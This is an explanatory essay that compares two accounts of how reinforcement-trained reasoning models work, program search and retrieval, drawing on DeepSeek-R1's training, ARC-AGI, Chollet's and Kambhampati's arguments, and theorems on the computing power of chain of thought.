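# Is chain-of-thought reasoning learned by reinforcement a form of program search?

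## What are reasoning models, and what is program search?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Program search, also known as program synthesis, is an older technique in which a computer generates candidate programs and tests them until one fits a specification or a handful of examples. In December 2024 François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argued that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 searched over chains of thought much as a program synthesizer searches over programs.

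### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot's entire output is produced by repeating this loop. In pre-training, developers feed the model a vast amount of text and adjust its internal weights so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The result is called the base model.

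If a model has to give 17 × 24 immediately, it must produce 408 from the question alone. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, both numbers are in the text it works from, and it only has to add them. Around 2022, researchers found that a prompt such as "think step by step" was often enough to make models do this. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes such reasoning as repeated next-token prediction. The model works the same way as before, but with more text to work from. The survey also warns that a chain of reasoning can contain mistakes or be made up after the fact to justify an answer.

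Prompting depends on the habits the base model picked up from its training text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes those habits by training the model on questions whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics problems with a known result and coding problems with test cases. OpenAI has published little about how it trained its models, so most people work from the open account in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cleanest case in the report is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the team trained directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any human-written examples of reasoning to copy.

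In one training step, the team draws 32 questions, and the current model writes 16 separate answers to each, including chains of thought. The answers differ because the software draws tokens at random. A rule-based checker compares each final answer with the known result, or compiles the code and runs it on the test cases. Answers earn one reward for being correct and another of equal weight for keeping the reasoning and the final answer inside the proper markers, but neither depends on the content of the reasoning.

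The rewards then have to become a direction for learning. DeepSeek used a method named group relative policy optimization, which grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If r_i is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and leave the formatting reward aside. The advantages then depend only on how many of the 16 came out right:

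| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A lone success on a hard question gets a strong push upward, and a lone failure on an easy question gets an equally strong push downward. When all 16 rewards are the same, the formula gives zero over zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, explains that implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator. The advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing in that round about how to answer a question it got wrong all 16 times. On hard questions most sampled answers earn no reward, so the group offers little guidance, a problem that *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) tries to fix.

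Finally, the training adjusts the weights. Tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable. To keep the adjustments small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). So if a chain of thought tries a wrong approach, recovers and ends in the right answer, the update makes the wrong approach more likely along with the recovery.

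DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, sampling 512 answers at each, or about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, the model's average score on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting over several tries raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Some of the growth came in a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The chains of thought began to include checks and fresh attempts. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation.

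Guo and colleagues give the base model much of the credit. Its pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. They say this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then selects and strengthens the good ones. Whether reinforcement learning does more than this is a separate dispute.

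The publicly released DeepSeek-R1 went through more stages. The team first trained the model on a few thousand conversational examples, then ran reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they next ran supervised training on roughly 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own outputs, followed by a last round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. The core procedure stayed the same. The answer key exists only in training, which is important for the comparison with program search. When a user asks the finished model a new question and gives it no tools, any checking has to happen inside the model's own output.

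### The five parts of a program search

A program search needs a language for writing candidate programs, an interpreter to run them, a prior to determine which to try first, a search procedure to go through them and an evaluator to judge the results. A small puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI illustrates all five. Here 0 is an empty cell, 1 is a blue cell and 2 is a red cell, and the solver must supply the missing output.

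```
             Input      Output
Example 1    1 1 0      0 2 2
             1 0 0      0 0 2
             0 0 0      0 0 0

Example 2    1 0 0      0 0 2
             1 0 0      0 0 2
             1 1 0      0 2 2

Test         1 0 0        ?
             1 1 1
             0 0 0
```

Most people quickly see that the rule is to flip the picture left to right and paint it red. A program search finds the same rule by a more tedious method.

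Suppose the language has five instructions: flip left to right, flip top to bottom, rotate a quarter turn clockwise, shift everything down a row, and paint blue cells red. A program is a sequence of these instructions. The choice of language limits what the search can find, because without the paint instruction no program of any length would solve the puzzle.

The interpreter carries out a program on a grid. Given "flip left to right, paint red" and the first example, it produces the mirrored blue shape and then the same shape in red. For ordinary code, the interpreter is a computer, which runs the same program on the same input the same way every time.

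Without information about the puzzle, the prior gives each instruction a probability of 1/5 and each two-step program 1/25. A better prior could use the fact that red appears in every output but no input. If it gave painting a probability of 1/2 and the left-right flip 1/4, the correct program would start with a probability of 1/8.

The simplest search procedure tries the shortest programs first, starting with the five one-step programs and then moving to the 25 two-step ones. The evaluator compares each result with the example outputs, cell by cell. All five one-step programs fail. "Turn a quarter clockwise, paint red" gets the first example right because the shape there is symmetric about its diagonal, but it fails the second. "Flip left to right, paint red" passes both. On the test input, it gives a top row of 0 0 2, a middle row of 2 2 2 and an empty bottom row.

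If the puzzle had come with only the first example, the quarter-turn program would also have passed, and its output for the test grid would have been wrong. The evaluator can only test programs against the examples it has. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced ARC, sketches a similar solver. The solver generates candidate programs in a purpose-built language, reuses pieces of programs that worked on earlier puzzles, and ranks the candidates that fit the examples by simplicity or by a learned estimate of likelihood. Chollet did not expect that choosing the simplest of these would be good enough.

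### What a good prior is worth

A computer can test thirty candidates quickly, but languages for real puzzles are larger. ARC-DSL, Michael Hodel's language for ARC, has 160 primitive functions, according to *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of research on the benchmark. Even ignoring the arguments that these functions take, there are 160^4 = 655,360,000 four-step programs. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all would take about seven and a half days. Testing all the five-step programs would take more than three years.

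If a prior gives the correct instruction a probability of 1/4 at each of the four steps, the right program has probability (1/4)^4, and a search that draws programs from the prior needs 4^4 = 256 tries on average. This reduces the number of tries by a factor of more than two million, even though the prior gives most of its probability to wrong instructions at every step.

The saving depends on the prior giving every needed step a reasonable probability. If it gives each of the four steps a probability of 1/4, the search takes 256 tries on average. Lowering one of those probabilities to 1/1,000 raises the average to 64,000. If one of them is zero, the search never finds the program. A prior built from experience therefore works best on problems like those it came from, and can be worse than no prior on a problem that needs an unusual step.

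Guidance also takes computing time, because a neural network that proposes each step runs far more slowly than a loop that tries everything. The review describes a trade-off between searching smartly and searching fast. According to the review, as of early 2025 nobody had built a learned guide for ARC that decisively beat well-engineered brute force. Similarly, Stockfish, for years the strongest chess program, relied on hand-written heuristics and very fast search until 2020, when adding a neural network finally improved its play.

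So far every candidate has taken the same time to run, but some real programs stop after ten steps and others never stop, and no general method can tell in advance which ones will stop. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that deals with this problem. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces it with two algorithms. If you don't know which will finish first, you can run both at half speed, and you will wait at most twice as long as the faster one would have taken alone. Levin's search does this with all programs at once and gives the more probable ones a larger share of the time.

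Written as a loop, following Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the procedure starts with a small time budget T. It runs every program q for at most P(q) × T steps, where P(q) is the program's prior probability. If nothing solves the problem, it doubles T and starts again. A program p that needs t(p) steps gets enough time once T exceeds t(p)/P(p). The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a whole round costs no more than T steps, and since the budget doubles each time, all the earlier rounds together cost less than the last one. The total search time is therefore about

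t(p) / P(p)

give or take a factor of about four. A program that runs for 1,000 steps and has a prior probability of 1/256 turns up after something like 256,000 steps. The running time here includes the time it takes to test the result, so slow checking makes for slow search.

This theoretical result is hard to beat, but the method is usually hopeless in practice. The factor 1/P(p) doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but *The New AI*, another overview of universal search, says it "may be huge". Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The factor is that large for a program of 500 bits, which is short, if the prior depends only on length and each extra bit halves a program's probability.

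Program search depends almost entirely on the prior, so the obvious step is to learn it. Ray Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a machine that writes trial programs symbol by symbol. The machine draws on what he called the guiding probability distribution, which gives the probability of the next symbol given the problem and the program so far, and it updates this distribution after each problem it solves. A language model in RLVR is similar in that it predicts the next symbol from a question and the text so far, and its probabilities also shift after success. But Solomonoff's machine runs every finished program on a known input and compares the result with the known output before accepting it. A reasoning model that answers a new question without tools has no separate component that does this.

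### ARC-AGI and intelligence as efficiency

The puzzle above is a miniature of the tasks in the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Each real task shows two to five pairs of grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to infer the unstated rule and apply it to one or more new inputs. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must build the output from nothing, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell counts as failure. The tasks call for no language and no facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and hold together, that some things act toward goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. Version 2, from 2025, keeps the format but combines several interacting rules in one task. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for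 a version 1 task and 300 seconds for version 2. (The paper that introduced version 2 gives 2.7 minutes.)

Program search did well early on version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search over hand-written operations. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 49% of those tasks were solved by at least one of that year's entries, mostly using variations on the same technique. They considered this a flaw in the test, because raw computing power could substitute for abstract reasoning on nearly half the tasks. They built version 2 to resist brute-force search, and the 2020 winner's program scored 1.6% on it.

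Their objection to brute force follows from Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. Skill alone shows little about intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill as he likes. Chollet counts a program synthesis engine that looks at an ARC task and writes a solution as the intelligent system. The solution is a "skill program" with no intelligence of its own, so the flip-and-paint program is not intelligent, however many grids it gets right.

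The definition also affects how we judge the efficiency of a search. A prior that cuts 655 million candidates to 256 makes a search look very efficient. But if the prior came from training on millions of similar puzzles, Chollet's measure counts all that experience against the system, which may then rate as less intelligent than a slower one that started with almost nothing. Two systems with the same score on the same puzzles can therefore have very different intelligence ratings.

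Not everyone accepts the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about artificial general intelligence, warns that the definition may tie general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark ends up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition, and he called his expectations about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative".

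## What is claimed, and what is the rival claim?

The program-search claim is that a reasoning model assembles and tests a new procedure for each new task. The rival claim, retrieval, is that the model recalls and adapts procedures or patterns already in its training data. Chollet made the best-known case for program search when OpenAI announced o3. The fullest case for retrieval comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in automated planning.

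### Chollet's argument about o3

The argument rests on a picture of ordinary language models that Chollet had given the year before in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. He started with word2vec, a 2013 system that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen", although nobody had trained the system to do this. He argued that a large language model holds millions of far more complex operations of this kind, which he called vector programs. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the instruction picks out one program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. The space of programs is continuous, so a slightly different wording picks out a slightly different program. People who try many wordings are therefore searching that space by hand.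 Chollet offered this as one mental model among several.

Chollet also distinguished two things that people call reasoning. The first is applying a learned method, as when someone who was taught at school how to solve ax + b = c solves any equation of that form. *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a forum post from before o3, reproduces his view that this is still memorization, one level up from memorizing the answers to particular equations. The second, which he valued much more, is working out the method knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He wrote that language models could not do this on their own but could be part of a search process that did.

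Then o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 tasks where GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet offered an explanation in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the announcement of the result by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. He argued that adapting to a new task requires reusable functions and the ability to combine them into a program that fits the task. Language models had long had the functions, but a model that answers directly retrieves one stored program and applies it, which fails if no stored program fits. In the flip-and-paint puzzle, a model may have encountered mirroring and recolouring thousands of times but never together. A chain of thought can apply one after the other, and Chollet regards that chain as the new program.

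OpenAI had not published how o3 finds the right chain of thought, and Chollet wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about the specifics. He thought o3 appeared to search over possible chains, perhaps like AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which explores a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the promising branches. A second model presumably judged the candidates. Of the five parts of a program search, the language is ordinary prose, the interpreter is a language model and the prior is the base model. The other two, the search procedure and the evaluator, were speculation, and without them o3 would only be making one well-informed guess.

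By the end of the post, Chollet had dropped his qualifications and stated that o3 worked by a form of program search. He also used the search to explain the cost, since a single task could take tens of millions of tokens. But OpenAI had asked for up to 1,024 samples per task, so the token total doesn't show whether any one chain contained a search. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different version from the one tested.

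The matter was still unsettled in the foundation's other posts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published three months before the o3 post, describes o1 both as a system that composes learned program components and as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". The foundation expected o1 to do well when it could reuse a known template and to struggle when it needed new reasoning. A table in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) lists o1 and both DeepSeek models as using no search, and only the o3 preview as using it. On that classification, Chollet's original claim covers one unreleased system, not reasoning models in general.

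A broader claim is that a chain of thought is a program. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a complete chain of thought can be thought of as a natural-language program that takes the model and the prompt as input and produces an output. Every complete chain is a program under this definition, whether the model tried fifty alternatives or recalled it whole, so the definition can't be used to choose between the two readings.

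It is also unclear what counts as the program. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, treat longer chains as longer programs. They compare two Google systems on the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. If 96 tokens are enough, most of the 138,000 can't be needed as instructions. They look more like a record of trying and checking, and Chollet and colleagues say that the extra length allows more exploration and verification. So a chain of thought may be one candidate program or the record of a search through several.

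### Two ways o3 fell short of the search Chollet wanted

Chollet had long recommended program search guided by deep learning as the best path to general intelligence, but he meant programs in code. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which a neural network suggests promising pieces from a library, a symbolic search assembles them into an exact program, and useful new pieces go back into the library for later problems. In the o3 post, Chollet named two differences between this design and what he took o3 to be doing.

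One limitation is that natural-language programs "cannot make contact with reality via execution". A computer can run the flip-and-paint program on the examples and check the results. A language model can also apply its rule to an example in writing and compare the grids, but it does both by the same kind of token prediction that produced the rule. Chollet expected such judgments to go wrong on tasks unlike the training data, which are the tasks for which he thought search was necessary.

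The other difference is that AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, whereas o3, Chollet wrote, relied on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. This objection became much weaker within six weeks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any such examples, and ARC Prize measured it at 14% on ARC-AGI-1, against 15.8% for R1, which was trained with them. ARC Prize concluded that human-labelled reasoning is unnecessary where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, but still necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. R1-Zero still depended on people more than AlphaZero did, because it started from a base model trained on human writing.

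### Kambhampati's case for retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argued that language models perform approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model in his account rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It may garble text it has seen many times or produce text that nobody has ever written. He attributed both its creativity and its hallucinations to this mixing and matching. Showing that a model's answer appears nowhere in its training data therefore does not refute him.

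He complains that a correct answer is poor evidence of how a system got it. His example is the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. To separate memory from planning, his group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30%. When they renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's score collapsed, while conventional planning software had no trouble.

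Reasoning models did much better on this test. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, reported results on 600 problems of each kind:

| Model | Ordinary names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 42.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The models solved half the renamed problems, which they could hardly have done if they depended on familiar wording. But changing the names lowered their scores by 45 points, so they had not fully grasped the rules. These are early reasoning models, and later ones may score higher.

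Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the improvement to generating and testing during training, so they need not suppose that the model searches when it answers. The model generates answers, the developer's checker tests them, and the benefit ends up in the weights. They call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The process depends on the base model already getting some answers right, and the explanation suggests that the model's guesses should get worse on problems much longer than those in training. Kambhampati calls this limit the inference horizon, and newer models seem to have extended it.

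He also warns against treating a model's intermediate tokens as its thoughts. His group studied small models that other researchers had trained on logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. The models' own logs often contained illegal steps, such as closing a node that was already closed, and sometimes still ended in the right answer. For Kambhampati, the safer assumption is that the extra text is an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

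P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

The added text doesn't have to make sense for this to be true. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. This is close to Chollet's account of prompting, in which people try different wordings until one brings up a better program. But in Chollet's account of o3, the chain contains instructions that the model carries out, so a wrong instruction should lead to a wrong result, whereas in Kambhampati's account the chain may only be a cue.

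Kambhampati can hold this view without thinking that reasoning models are weak. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and he told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". His working hypothesis is that these models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the proof. But OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, so outsiders could not use it to settle the question.

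### Three grades of retrieval

"Retrieval" covers abilities of very different strength. A system that only recalls text can solve 3x + 5 = 47 if the equation and its answer, 14, appeared together in the training data. A system with a template for ax + b = c can subtract 5, divide by 3, and do the same with other numbers. The template doesn't fit 3x + 5 = x + 47, but a system that also recalls how to move terms across the equals sign can combine the two procedures to get 2x = 42 and then x = 21, though it may never have used them together before.

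Someone who knew only arithmetic could solve the original equation by trial. Setting x to 10 gives 35, which is too low, and setting it to 20 gives 65, which is too high, so x is between 10 and 20. If they then noticed that subtracting 5 and dividing by 3 undoes the two operations, and that the same steps work for other numbers, they would have invented the template, which is what Chollet means by synthesizing a program.

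Recall of text is the easiest form of retrieval to test. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to the answers of two language models from the company Cohere. They used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a document and retraining, because actually retraining without each one would have taken far too much computation. They asked the models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points.

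The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were present elsewhere in the sample. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, and many of the most influential ones showed how to calculate a slope in code or with a formula.

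Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". That is fair if retrieval means recalling text. But if the model had learned a template for slopes, you would also expect a document to help with every slope question, and Chollet counts template filling as retrieval. The study doesn't show models combining procedures from different kinds of problem. Its models were also small and hadn't been through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so it leaves open what RLVR adds.

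On the strongest retrieval reading, therefore, the model can have all three abilities, including combining procedures. It can produce a new mathematical proof, provided that the steps are familiar and training has made it likely to combine them. That makes this reading very close to the program-search reading.

### From search to retrieval by degrees

The two readings, search and recall, can describe the same procedure with different priors. If the prior gives the right program a probability of 1/256, finding it takes 256 tries on average, and most people would call that search. At a probability of 0.9, it takes about 1.1 tries, and most people would call that recall.

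Reinforcement learning can move a system from one end to the other. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 64 attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The average number of attempts needed falls from 64 to 2. The search is still needed, but most of it now happens earlier, on the developer's computers and with the developer's answer key. Kambhampati's phrase about compiling reasoning into retrieval describes this shift, and a supporter of program search could accept it as an explanation of how a good prior forms.

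A model can produce something new in very few tries. If it gives each of four familiar steps a high probability in the right circumstances, it may write an unprecedented combination of them on its first attempt. A model could also try fifty memorized templates before finding the one that fits, without producing anything new. Researchers therefore have to measure the number of candidates separately from the novelty of the combination. ARC Prize points out that people solving ARC puzzles consider only a handful of possibilities and check them carefully. What does the checking matters as well, because a model gains little from trying many candidates if it can't recognize the right one.

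Chollet's own descriptions have moved along this scale. In January 2025, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, in a remark reposted by the software developer Simon Willison. A year later, Chollet and colleagues held that AI reasoning was still tied to what a model knows in a way that human reasoning is not. He went further at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models failed at the benchmark's unfamiliar games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and had a "very low ability" to recombine what they knew, which is close to Kambhampati's view. A reader of the earlier forum post had already objected that the student who memorizes and the one who improvises might differ only in degree.

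In their purer forms, the readings still lead to different expectations:

| Question | Program-search reading | Retrieval reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can a chain of thought be a program? | Yes. The model carries out its steps, including on new inputs. | Only loosely. The text makes a familiar answer more likely. |
| Does the written reasoning do the computing? | Changing a necessary step changes the answer. | Wrong or meaningless text can work almost as well. |
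| Do models search? | They try different approaches to a hard task and reject bad ones for good reasons. | They follow one likely path, and signs of doubt are often imitation. |
| Does reinforcement learning find anything new? | The trained model solves problems that the base model misses even with many tries. | The trained model finds in one try what the base model found in many. |
| What does running code add? | It supplies the reliable interpreter and evaluator that prose lacks. | It filters guesses from a model that still works by recall. |
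| What do failures look like? | They increase with the number of steps and the size of the search. | They increase with distance from familiar wording, patterns and problem sizes. |
| What happens on unfamiliar tasks? | More computation on the task helps, even without similar training examples. | Scores depend on how much similar material the model has seen. |
| Is an ingredient of general intelligence missing? | Recombination has arrived, though checking and efficiency may need work. | The ability to go beyond learned procedures is still missing. |

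## Can a chain of thought be a program?

In principle, a chain of thought can be a program. Computer scientists have proved that a language model that writes intermediate steps and reads them back can carry out any procedure a computer can, if it has room for enough steps. A model that answers at once almost certainly can't. But in most of these proofs, the program is in the model's weights and the chain of thought serves as scratch paper. For Chollet's claim about o3 to hold, the model has to come up with a new procedure and then follow it.

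### Why writing adds computing power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text at the same time, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Results only move up the stack, so a model with 32 layers goes through 32 stages of computation before it produces a token, however long or hard the question is. A longer question only adds work within each stage.

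When the software runs the stack again for the next token, a result that took all 32 layers to compute goes in at the bottom, and the new pass can build on it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of written steps. (Some models gain depth by looping through their layers instead, without writing anything.)

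A shell game shows the difference. There are five cups with a ball under cup 1, and someone reads out a list of swaps. To follow the ball you only need to remember which cup it is under. A device like this is a finite automaton: it has a fixed number of states, here five, and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the next instruction. A model that writes as it goes would produce the right-hand column:

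| Instruction | Ball is now under cup |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Swap 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Swap 2 and 5 | 4 |
| Swap 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Swap 2 and 5 | 5 |

Each line depends only on the line above and one instruction. A model that can write one line this way can work through a list of any length, as long as the text fits in its context window and it makes no mistakes.

Without writing, the model has to get from the list straight to cup 5. If it spent a layer on each swap, it would run out of layers on a long list. It could do better by merging neighbouring instructions. "Swap 1 and 3" followed by "swap 3 and 4" amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups. The model can merge all such pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging and a thousand take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list,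 but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list still needs more layers than the model has. Most complexity theorists believe that no other method avoids this limit, though nobody has proved it.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this game with arbitrary rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one item in five. With written steps, even shallow models learned the task. Li and colleagues also trained models to output the same intermediate results without reading them back, and those models did not solve it well. So the extra information in training wasn't enough, and the models needed the loop of writing steps and reading them back.

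The limit on direct answers may not matter for short inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough to run any finite automaton on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on inputs of up to 440,000. Real models fall far short of this. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six words when they had to answer directly.

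### What the theorems cover

The central results come from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They ask what a transformer can compute if it may write a certain number of steps for an input of length n:

| Steps allowed | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Little more, and they found no concrete problem where it helps |
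| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, known as the regular languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The last row covers most practical computing, including sorting a list or solving a system of linear equations.

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how this works without storing the tape. At each step, the model writes down the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the model adds up the past moves to locate the machine, finds the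 last time it was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote then. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer's t written steps in roughly t² + n² steps of its own. If t is polynomial, so is t² + n², which is why the two classes match exactly.

These proofs rely on some idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, gives equal weight to the best matches and none to anything else. They let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and slightly change how layers normalize their inputs and which positions a token can draw on. The claim that models without written steps can't run every automaton also depends on the unproved belief about merging tricks, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

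Later work has removed the least realistic assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ordinary form of attention is enough, although its construction may need exponentially more steps than the machine it imitates. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids that slowdown by letting the model get slightly deeper and wider as the text gets longer. By the paper's calculation, a common 16-bit number format would be enough for texts of around 10^38 tokens. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that allowing more steps keeps making new problems solvable, even when the increase is only from n steps to n^1.01.

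Feng and colleagues obtained similar results for school mathematics. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth can't evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations without writing out intermediate steps, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation can do the arithmetic with five layers and solve the equations with four, and its size doesn't have to grow with the problem.

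The program's location matters for the program-search reading, and in both proofs the researchers build the program into the model. The chain of thought only records the program's steps as it runs. Merrill and Sabharwal build a different transformer for each Turing machine, with the machine's rules in the weights. Li and colleagues show that T written steps can reproduce any logic circuit with T gates, but each token is only the output of one gate. The circuit's wiring diagram is built into the model, and they allow a different model for every input length.

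*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) comes closer to what Chollet has in mind. It proves that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program that the transformer interprets. A prompt and a chain of thought are both text that the model reads, so a model could in principle write such a program for itself, though the theorem doesn't show how it would find one.

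### A rule and a record of one run

A program is a general rule that applies to new inputs, while an execution trace records what happened on one run. In the shell game, the program is "if a swap names the ball's cup, move the ball to the other cup named", and the trace is 3, 4, 4, 2, 5. The trace can't be used to track the ball through a different list of swaps.

A chain of thought can contain either or both. In the flip-and-paint puzzle, the test grid had the rows 1 0 0, 1 1 1 and 0 0 0, with 1 for blue and 2 for red. Here are three chains of thought that could lead to the right answer:

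| Chain of thought | Contents |
|---|---|
| Flip the grid left to right and paint the blue cells red. | Rule |
| 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 2. 1 1 1 becomes 2 2 2. The last row stays empty. | Trace |
| Flipping left to right and painting blue red fits both examples. So 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 2, 1 1 1 becomes 2 2 2, and the last row stays empty. | Rule and trace |

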